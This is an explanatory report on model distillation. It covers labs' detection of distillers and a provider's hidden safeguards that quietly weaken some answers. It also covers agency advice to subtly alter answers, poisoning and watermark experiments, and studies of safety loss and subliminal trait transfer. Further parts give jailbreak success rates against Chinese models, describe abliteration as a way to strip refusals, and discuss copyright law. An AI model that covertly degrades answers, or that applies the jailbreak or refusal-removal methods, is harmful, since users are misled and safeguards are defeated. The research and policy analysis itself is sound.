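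Anthropic's February and September reports describe new classifiers, identity checks and limits on access to reasoning. Neither mentions any change to how long the company keeps data or to its zero-retention contracts. A provider worried about distillation has reason to keep more data, but companies that handle medical or legal records have good reason to object.

The February report shows how much a lab can learn even from metadata, the information about a request apart from its content. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's campaign with senior employees' public profiles, though it published no names. The researchers had allegedly used false accounts to break Anthropic's terms, but the same methods could identify a journalist or dissident in China who uses a reseller because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. Anthropic has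 not said it does this, but customers have to trust it not to.

The September report raises a different problem, because many of the people whose data Anthropic saw had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests without telling them. Xiaomi's traffic contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users, in at least a dozen languages. Moonshot also relayed requests from a user Anthropic judged was probably connected with China's military. The user was analysing video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to decide whether one person was behaving abnormally.

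The Chinese companies are mainly responsible for these disclosures, but Anthropic publicly described individual users' work that it had learned about from the relayed requests. It left out their names, but an employer might recognise a project from the description. A lab could reduce this risk by limiting which employees can read the requests and by deleting other people's personal data once an investigation ends.

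### Open and hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a classifier to detect distillation attempts. When the classifier detected one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. Anthropic handled requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry the same way. A distiller could still train on Opus's answers but would know they weren't Fable's.

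According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic hid only Fable's restriction on frontier AI development. Fable still answered requests about building systems to train language models or designing chips for them, but less effectively. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a long technical document that comes with a new model, but not in the launch announcement.

The system card named three methods, all of which leave the user with a normal-looking answer. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before it reached Fable. The company could also use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it generates text. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of additional or existing parameters.

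The 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect would come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For most customers the effect would be negligible. But if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic each, roughly 30% or more of their requests would have received a weakened answer:

$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%} = 30\%$$

The true share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers often are. Either way, an average over all traffic doesn't show how much the restriction could matter to a small group.

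Within two days of the release, Anthropic gave in to the protests and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 as well, telling users when it did so. According to a reader's comment under the essay, this came with a much higher rate of false positives, which Anthropic hoped to reduce. Another reader was switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and the answers were so good that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told. This suggests that a hidden restriction would be hard to detect.

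### The agencies' advice

Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a hidden method against distillation itself, advising American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copying would be less useful. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice applies to requests a provider has identified as malicious with high confidence, and that the provider wouldn't tell the user.

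Altering answers has one advantage over a ban. A distiller who receives altered answers may spend weeks collecting them and then train on bad data, whereas a banned distiller knows to open another account. Distillers can also learn from visible blocks, as the lab with 12,000 test requests did. A hidden defence would still have given that lab some clues, because the lab could see whether an answer contained Claude's reasoning.

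TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that each mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to find out. How often this would happen depends on how strong the suspicion must be before a provider alters an answer. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected malicious distillation attempts", a looser standard than Hsiao's "high-confidence" requests. If a provider altered every answer that a classifier flagged, and 1 request in 10,000 were distillation, 92% of the altered answers would go to honest customers. If the provider waited for evidence from a whole network of linked accounts, that figure would be far smaller.

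TNW also reports that the agencies want providers to inform legitimate researchers. Providers could do that for researchers who have already proved their identity. Informing other honest users would be harder, because a provider that could reliably recognise them wouldn't have flagged them in the first place.

An altered answer can also do more damage than a refusal, because a customer who could have gone elsewhere after a refusal may instead install a subtly faulty program. The risk is smaller if the provider makes the answer less informative without making it wrong, for example by leaving out an explanation.

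Distillers may also notice that answers have been altered. One commenter on the Fable essay predicted that Chinese labs would learn to recognise weakened answers within hours and treat them like refusals. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model at full strength could do this so easily. The agencies' own advisory gives the first view some support, saying that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for evaluating answers and detecting such countermeasures. In mathematics and programming, a distiller can also check answers and discard the wrong ones, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1. Subtle faults would be harder to find in essays or advice.

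### Tests of altered answers

Jiang tested nine ways of changing a teacher's answers, and most did little to the student. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang measured each defence by dividing the student's score under it by the score without it:

$$\text{effectiveness of distillation} = \frac{\text{student's score with the defence}}{\text{student's score without it}}$$

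Nine defences were each tested three times, giving 27 results, where 1 means that the defence had no effect. All but one of the results were between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception was the mathematics result, which fell to 0.46 when Jiang removed the teacher's reasoning.

One group of defences had a second model paraphrase each answer. At the strongest setting, the student solved 69.4% of the mathematics problems, slightly more than the 67.8% it solved after training on the originals. The gap is only 8 problems out of 500, so paraphrasing probably made no difference. Cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens also had little effect.

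Jiang also tried poisoning, in which the teacher deliberately wrote plausible wrong answers to some questions. With 30% of the answers poisoned, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Its score on a programming test rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, which is about 4 extra problems out of 164 and could easily be chance. In mathematics, none of the three poisoning levels changed the score by more than about 3%.

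This weakens the case for the agencies' advice. A provider can't give wrong answers to 30% of its honest customers, so it would have to poison only the accounts it suspected, and even then the wrong answers might barely harm the student. Jiang's distiller also asked each question only once and trained on every answer, so one that filtered out wrong answers should do at least as well.

But the experiment may understate the effect of poisoning. If the student learned little mathematics even from the clean answers, poisoned answers could not have reduced its learning by much. Jiang also never poisoned more than 30% of the answers, whereas a provider that was sure it had identified a distiller could alter every one. A better test would start with a student that clearly improves on clean data and use a frontier teacher from a different model family.

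### Marking text for later tracing

A watermark might later show that a distiller trained on a model's answers, though it can't prevent the training. In a common design, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each word, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the "green" half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words. A student model trained on enough of this text can pick up the same preference.

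Suppose that a suspect model writes *n* words and *g* of them are green. Without a watermark, about half should be green. The distance from that expectation, measured in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 52% of 10,000 words are green, then *g* is 5,200 and *z* is 4. Chance alone would produce a result that high only about once in 30,000 tests. With 1,000 words, the same 52% gives a *z* of about 1.3, which is too low to rule out chance. A provider that can query the suspect model without restriction can keep going until it has enough text.

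Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in 2024 by training models on watermarked text. When they could examine the student's weights, they detected this training with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. This is promising for checking models like Kimi K3, whose weights are public.

A watermark also avoids the base-rate problem, because the provider can put it in everyone's answers without deciding who is a distiller. Its main weakness is that a distiller can have another model rewrite the text. Jiang's results suggest that rewriting would do little harm to the distiller's model, since the student learned just as well from paraphrased answers.

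### Other misuse

Linking fraudulent accounts can also help against other crimes. Anthropic's September report describes a group of dating apps that used Claude to run false profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps had about three AI profiles for every real person. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. But most of the Claude accounts involved belonged to proxy networks based in China, and Anthropic says its general systems against account abuse often disrupt such networks.

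A classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning would probably have missed this, because the operator wanted ordinary conversation. The benefit comes mainly from tracing accounts, payments and resellers. Distillation investigations also uncovered surveillance work by chance, including a tool for Chinese police that compared a person's movements with police records. Anthropic found the tool only because DeepSeek had forwarded the engineers' requests.

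Defences against other misuse can also hinder distillers, as Fable's cyber safeguards did when Zhipu tried to copy its hacking skills.

It is harder to say whether the hunt for distillers takes effort away from other safety work. Computing power is probably not the main constraint, if a classifier for all traffic adds only about 1% to costs. Experienced investigators are scarcer, and one who spends a month tracing Alibaba's accounts can't spend that month investigating dating scams or biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't say in its February and September reports how it divides this work. It could publish how many investigators it assigns to each kind of misuse and how long each kind of case goes undetected. If scam and weapons cases began taking longer to detect while distillation cases took less time, that would suggest that protecting the company's commercial interests was displacing safety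 work.

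## Whether safety training survives distillation

Labs defend their restrictions partly on safety grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic predicted that models built through illicit distillation would be "unlikely to retain" American labs' safeguards. In October, it said that distilled models had "in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". This later claim is about what companies have released, and it could be true even if distillation itself did no damage, since a company may do little safety work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is more cautious. It warns of misuse when someone copies a model's core abilities without its safety measures, but doesn't say how often that happens.

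### What a student can learn from text

A student can't inherit external safeguards, but it might inherit safety training, which changes what the teacher writes. Refusals are the most visible effect of safety training, and a student can copy them only if they are in its training data.

Distillers have good reason to leave refusals out of their training data. Suppose a distiller asks for 1,000 working cyberattacks and the teacher refuses 700 times. If the distiller trains on everything, 70% of the examples teach the student to refuse. But if it keeps only the working attacks, as DeepSeek kept only correct solutions to reasoning problems, it discards all 700 refusals and trains the student only on the 300 requests the teacher fulfilled.

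Most of the campaigns would have produced few refusals anyway, because they concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. But a distiller who wants cautious behaviour can prompt the model for it, as DeepSeek allegedly did with politically sensitive questions. A company could use the same method to collect examples of the model refusing to help with biological weapons.

Safety training also affects broader tendencies, such as whether a model warns about risks or admits that it is unsure. A student might pick these up from ordinary answers, or it might copy the content and drop the caution. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that keeps the main advice but omits the warnings, which a high similarity score could hide. Hasan tested students from the Qwen and Llama families. After the Qwen student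 was trained on its teacher's answers, the average similarity in meaning between their answers rose from 0.788 to 0.862. A judge model could still pick out the teacher's answer more often than by guessing, although its advantage over chance fell from 0.158 to 0.081.

### Students of a safer teacher

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight student models on almost nothing but safety data. The models already had safety training from their own developers. The researchers sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, trained the students on its responses, and then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts.

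| Model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The student models were initially less safe than o1-mini, so imitating it should have made them safer, but none improved. Llama's change was small enough to be due to chance. The other two consistently got worse when the researchers repeated the training.

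The way o1-mini refused may partly explain the damage. A second model classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or of an unsafe role-play. The students may have learned that these subjects were acceptable without learning what o1-mini would refuse to say about them. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, the damage shrank or reversed, and two of the models gave fewer unsafe answers.

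The students also lost between 5 and 8 points on a test of school mathematics. Training on o1-mini's refusals shouldn't have taught them bad arithmetic, so the narrow training probably overwrote some of what they already knew, including some of their original safety training. The study had no comparison group trained on refusals from another source, so it can't show whether the effect was specific to o1-mini's text or would have followed from any similar training.

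*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a larger loss of safety. A Llama 3 8B model trained on answers from the medical model Meditron-7B gave unsafe completions for 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts, compared with 23 for the original Llama. But Meditron itself gave unsafe completions for 33, so it had little safety to pass on, and the distilled model may have learned some of its unsafe behaviour from Meditron.

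### The same damage from harmless data

Other kinds of training besides distillation also weaken refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on harmless instructions made them more likely to follow harmful ones. They saw similar effects with the Alpaca data set, which Stanford had generated using an OpenAI model, and with Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks had written by hand.

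*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compares distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, using three small models that already had safety training. One version of each model was trained only on Dolly's human answers. Another was also trained to match the word probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests on two safety tests.

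| Student | Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

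Every model became less safe under both methods. On HarmBench, distillation clearly did more damage to Llama and Gemma. The two methods had similar effects elsewhere, and Gemma's safety on SORRY-Bench fell sharply even without a teacher.

These results are for training in a chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. Without the markers, distillation raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench only to 19.2%, although Llama's on HarmBench still reached 29.8%. The researchers mainly blame the student's use of the format. But when only the student used it, Llama's HarmBench rate was 13.4%, so the largest safety losses occurred only when both teacher and student used it. A company building a chatbot would normally use the chat format.

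A rival with only API access can't match the teacher's probabilities, so the experiment probably overstates the damage a rival would face. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous study that found matching probabilities did about 50% more damage than training on text. The loss from output distillation may therefore be close to the loss from ordinary fine-tuning.

The studies also didn't test how well a company could repair the damage by adding its own safety training after distillation. Their results support Anthropic's prediction for a student model that gets no further safety training, but they can't show that a finished commercial model has to be unsafe.

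### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in "Subliminal Learning" (2025). They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

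The researchers then tried a teacher model previously trained to behave badly. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on what remained still sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The filtering failed because the trait lay in statistical patterns that no reader would notice.

The effect generally required teacher and student to start from the same model. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher didn't pass its preferences to a Qwen student, for example. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why the shared start matters. Suppose both models begin with parameters *θ*, and extra training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount *δ*. On an input *x*, the teacher's output then changes by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how each parameter affects the output for that input. If the student takes one small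 training step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters move by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

To see whether this step takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever *x* is about. Imitating lists of numbers can therefore move it towards loving owls. The guarantee does not hold if the student starts with different parameters, because *J* is then different and the same movement would affect its behaviour differently.

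Chinese labs start from their own pretrained models, so neither Claude's good dispositions nor its flaws are likely to reach Kimi or GLM in this hidden way. The models can still learn both from the visible content of the text.

The condition is much easier to meet inside one company, where a lab can distil a model into another version with the same starting parameters. Checking the training text may then not be enough to keep out an unwanted trait. This could matter for Kimi K3, whose final version learned from nine specialist models. If the specialists and the final version shared starting parameters, an unwanted trait in one specialist could spread to the final version even without distillation from an American model.

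### Official tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several models whose developers have been accused of distillation. In September 2025, NIST reported that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update of R1, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to bypass a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison answered 8%.

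The American models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If the jailbreak test included gpt-oss, open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's result. An open-weight model may still resist a simple jailbreak until someone alters its weights.

DeepSeek's later V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request in a test by the research organisation FAR.AI. But *Security Stress Test* also reports that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. V4 Pro had clearly had some safety training, but DeepSeek hadn't fixed a weakness that was already public.

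Some open-weight models do better on standard tests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of Claude on well-known safety benchmarks. Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, according to Lambert, so a developer can rely heavily on other models' outputs and still build a model that refuses reliably. However, the benchmarks are public and most of the models score near the top, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle new attacks.

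Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had mixed safety results. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the company had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

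In ten longer tasks, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to act as an agent and build software that exploited a known flaw. It never refused. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise harmful wording but not harmful kinds of work. The requests didn't mention a crime, and security staff do similar work to test their own systems, so a model that checks only for malicious wording wouldn't refuse them.

In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their external safeguards switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. This fairly compares what a malicious user can get from each model. It doesn't show how much safer the American models are without those external safeguards, which a study of distillation would need to measure.

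The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. Its cyber skills were well below those of the best American models. In 41 exploit tasks, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The testers had turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the evaluation doesn't compare the models' willingness to help.

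### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the strongest case for the labs' safety argument because, according to Anthropic, Zhipu collected an American model's solutions to hacking challenges before releasing it. In August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5.

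Zhipu gives a different account of where the skill came from. It attributes every improvement in *GLM-5.3* to further training of the base model behind GLM-5.2, and says on the model's developer page that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Zhipu also told Axios that it had let the model practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. This doesn't rule out Anthropic's account, because practice works better after training on a few solutions from a stronger model.

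Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

The model's own refusals proved weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the security company Irregular also found the model unusually capable. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model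 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so differences in their behavior should come from later training. If the same testers gave both models the same malicious requests and GLM-5.3 complied more often, the cause could be training on American models' solutions, hacking practice during Zhipu's own training, or weaker safety training. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 used different attacks, so their results can't be compared this way. GLM-5.2 is also an imperfect baseline because Zhipu may have used distilled data to train it too.

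### Why released models are easy to misuse

The tests of released models don't isolate any damage distillation does to safety. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have all been accused of distillation, but their models differ from Claude in so many ways that a gap in safety could have several causes.

Developers' choices partly explain how weak a model's safeguards are. Companies accused of distillation have released models with different weaknesses, and GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. DeepSeek could have trained V4 Pro against a jailbreak that was already public. Zhipu also chose to protect GLM-5.3 only temporarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after two weeks of testing with vetted partners, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models they consider most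 capable of exploiting software flaws. Zhipu defended its decision by saying that open-source developers and small security teams need such tools too. Fasano and colleagues agree that the model's skills can help defenders.

Publishing a model's weights makes its safeguards easier to remove, whether or not its developer trained it on another lab's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says that someone with the weights can strip out safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. One method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it. Because its testers changed only the wording of requests and not the weights, CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

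Whether safety training survived distillation hardly matters for someone who can alter an open-weight model. It matters more for people who use the model without changing it, including businesses that put it in their products and attackers who don't know how to retrain it.

### Whether a lab could make safety travel with ability

A lab that expects some copying could try to make its models' caution harder to separate from their skills. A distiller can easily discard plain refusals, but would find it harder to remove caution that is part of a useful answer. For example, a coding model could check whether a security test is authorised before starting it, or a chemistry model could include safe handling in each step of its answer.

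*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested a related method, in which students learn from a teacher's reasoning about safety. Safety reasoning can pass to another model this way, but how safe the student became depended on the teacher. Larger or more capable teachers didn't always produce safer students, though students of smaller teachers lost more of their general ability.

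This conflicts with the labs' main defence against copying, which is to hide reasoning traces. If a trace shows the model considering whether a request is dangerous, hiding it withholds that example of caution along with the problem-solving. A lab could instead publish a separate collection of safety reasoning, which would give away much less of the ability it wants to protect. Companies that wanted safer models could use the collection, but others would ignore it.

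*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that safety behaviour can transfer much better when the developer tries to transfer it. The researchers pushed a teacher model's internal activity towards refusing until the model refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student models learned the teacher's safety behaviour but didn't refuse harmless requests. The method requires control over the teacher's internal activity, which API customers don't have.

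In Zhang's experiment, the students did better after the researchers removed o1-mini's more nuanced responses. This suggests that a lab that wanted copies to refuse reliably might have to make its own model's refusals blunter. That would make the model less useful to honest users, because a careful partial answer often helps them more than a flat refusal.

### Whether turning distillers away makes their models safer

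Blocking a distiller could make its model less capable and so less able to do harm, but the model could also lack whatever caution it would have copied. Let *a* be the chance that a model can complete a dangerous task if it tries, and *u* the chance that it tries when a malicious user asks. The user succeeds with probability *a* × *u*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that losing the teacher's answers lowers *a* from 0.30 to 0.24 but raises *u* from 0.5 to 0.7. If someone removes an open-weight model's refusals, *u* becomes 1 with or without those answers.

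| How the attacker uses the model | With the teacher's answers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's service | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| From open weights, with refusals removed | 0.30 | 0.24 |

In this example, refusing the distiller makes the service slightly more dangerous and the altered model less dangerous. Students in the experiments gained no safety from their teachers and usually lost some, so there is little reason to expect *u* to rise this much. That strengthens the case for refusing, especially when the distiller plans to publish the weights.

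The benefit depends on *a* falling. Zhipu allegedly turned to other models when Fable's cyber safeguards hindered it, and it could also train through practice, so one lab's refusal may only cause a delay.

Cutting off access could also make a company less willing to cooperate on safety. A Chinese lab with a lawful account could get advice about safeguards from its provider. But DeepSeek and Zhipu already had the means to do more safety training, and better relations wouldn't necessarily have changed their priorities.

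### Separating distillation from the developer's choices

A controlled experiment could show how much safety is lost in distillation and how much a developer can restore. Researchers would take an open-weight base model that has had no safety training and comes from a different family from the teacher. They would train three copies on answers to the same prompts, including some harmful ones:

| Copy | Source of the answers |
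|---|---|
| Control | People, with refusals to harmful requests |
| Full distillation | The teacher, with its refusals |
| Filtered distillation | The teacher, without its refusals |

They would test each copy, then give all three the same safety training and test them again. The first tests would show whether a student learns caution as well from the teacher as from people, and how much of that caution comes from refusals. The second would show whether ordinary safety training repairs any loss of caution. If all three copies ended up equally safe, the weak safeguards of released models would mainly reflect their developers' choices. If the filtered copy remained less safe, distillation would have done harm that ordinary safety training didn't fully repair.

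The tests should include direct requests, jailbreaks and long hacking tasks without malicious wording, because GLM-5.2 did well on direct requests and failed on the long tasks. They should also include harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. With only 50 prompts, as in the medical study, researchers couldn't reliably distinguish a 10% rate of unsafe answers from a 15% rate. With 1,000 prompts for each model, that difference would be more than three times its standard error. To measure the separate effect of open weights, the researchers could then try to remove each copy's refusals and record the cost.

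Anthropic could provide part of the answer sooner. It has already trained student models on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning to measure how well they program, and it could give the same models a set of harmful requests and publish how often they refuse.

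## What the law has achieved against distillation

As of early December 2026, no frontier lab was known to have sued a distiller or a proxy reseller, so there was no known ruling or settlement. Court records might still contain a case the press has missed. In June, Chen and Zhang reported a Chinese expert's complaint that Anthropic was using litigation to maintain a monopoly, but Anthropic had made its accusations in public reports and a letter to senators.

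Labs have reason to doubt they would win in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argued that labs' terms might be largely unenforceable. They knew of labs that had suspended accounts, but of none that had asked a court for damages or an injunction.

Variant's *License to Distill* builds on their article but is more optimistic about some claims. It separates how a distiller gets a model's answers from what it does with them. It argues that a lab has a strong case against someone who used false accounts, but a weak one against an honest customer who trained on answers it had paid for. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest labs, so it has an interest in the honest customer winning.

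### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright would be the strongest claim because it applies to everyone, including a company that bought the answers from a reseller. The lab would have to prove that it owns a protected work and that the distiller copied it without permission or a defence such as fair use.

Ownership is the main obstacle to a copyright claim. American copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office applies this rule to machine-written text. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, and copyright doesn't protect the result because the machine determines the rhymes, wording and structure. Henderson and Lemley conclude that if anyone has rights in a model's answer, it is probably a user who contributed something creative. Anthropic's terms also assign any rights in the answers to the customer.

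Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo took a broader view of authorship in 2019. They argued that the person who programs and trains a machine, or the person who requests a result from it, often contributes enough to be the result's author. Even if a court agreed, a lab could not use this argument until it stopped assigning its rights to customers. Customers would probably object to losing ownership of programs and documents they had paid for.

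A lab could instead argue that the answers derive from its model's weights, as a film derives from a novel. But an automated process sets the weights, and copyright doesn't cover a procedure, system or method of operation. The lab could reply that copyright protects compiled programs, which are also just numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program comes from code that people wrote, while nobody writes a model's weights in that way.

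The training data is no better a basis for ownership. The United States has no separate right in databases, and collecting everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. A lab that claimed its model's answers derived from the training data would also help the authors who are suing labs over that data.

The same gap weakens a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Courts have distinguished between using someone else's password and defeating a lock. In 2004, a court dismissed a claim against a company that had entered a competitor's database with a third party's password. In 2007, another court found that Ticketmaster would probably win against a company whose software defeated its CAPTCHA tests. Tricking Claude into revealing encrypted reasoning looks more like the Ticketmaster case, but Anthropic would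 still have to show that the lock protects a copyrighted work.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, a publisher won a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing product on the publisher's text. The product was a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which anyone may copy. To train it, Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a question and four to six passages, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

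The writers based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law, with a link to the relevant passage of the opinion. The passages the writers graded "great" were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge examined 2,830 headnotes and held that no reasonable jury could deny that Ross's contractors had copied 2,243 of them.

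The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright. The court also rejected Ross's fair use defence because Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The ruling awarded no money.

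Ross's method was technically close to distillation. Westlaw's editors had worked out which passage answered which question, and Ross trained a competing search engine on their judgements. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, because the search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions.

Westlaw's headnotes differ legally from Claude's answers because people wrote them. Westlaw's editors decided which points mattered and how to express them, and Thomson Reuters registered the copyright. Anthropic can't show the same kind of authorship, and it has given its customers whatever rights exist in the answers. The appeals court also stressed that the Westlaw case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

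If a lab did own its model's answers, the ruling would help it, because a distilled model competes with its teacher even more directly than Ross competed with Westlaw. But labs are usually the defendants in copyright cases, and lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in those cases almost immediately. Anthropic relied on fair use when authors sued it over their books. The judge accepted that defence for the training, but not for the piracy claims that Anthropic later settled. A lab that asked a court to narrow fair use in a lawsuit against a distiller would give authors an argument to use against the lab.

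A lab could try to distinguish the cases by pointing out that a chatbot doesn't replace a novel the way a distilled model replaces its teacher. It probably couldn't avoid liability by changing its model afterwards. *Position* (2026), which examines claims over training data in general, argues that liability arises from acquiring and copying the data, so altering a model's outputs later can't undo it.

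Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law is an obvious candidate for that rule. A broader merger doctrine would further weaken a lab's position, since many model answers are short facts, calculations or standard pieces of code.

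### Promises not to train a competitor

To win a contract claim, a lab must prove that the customer accepted the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance is usually easy to prove because courts routinely enforce terms that people click to accept when they open an account.

Labs' bans on training with their models' output vary in scope. In the versions of the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected, OpenAI prohibited using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", while Microsoft prohibited using data from its AI services to train any other AI service, even one that didn't compete. Meta had a similar restriction for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

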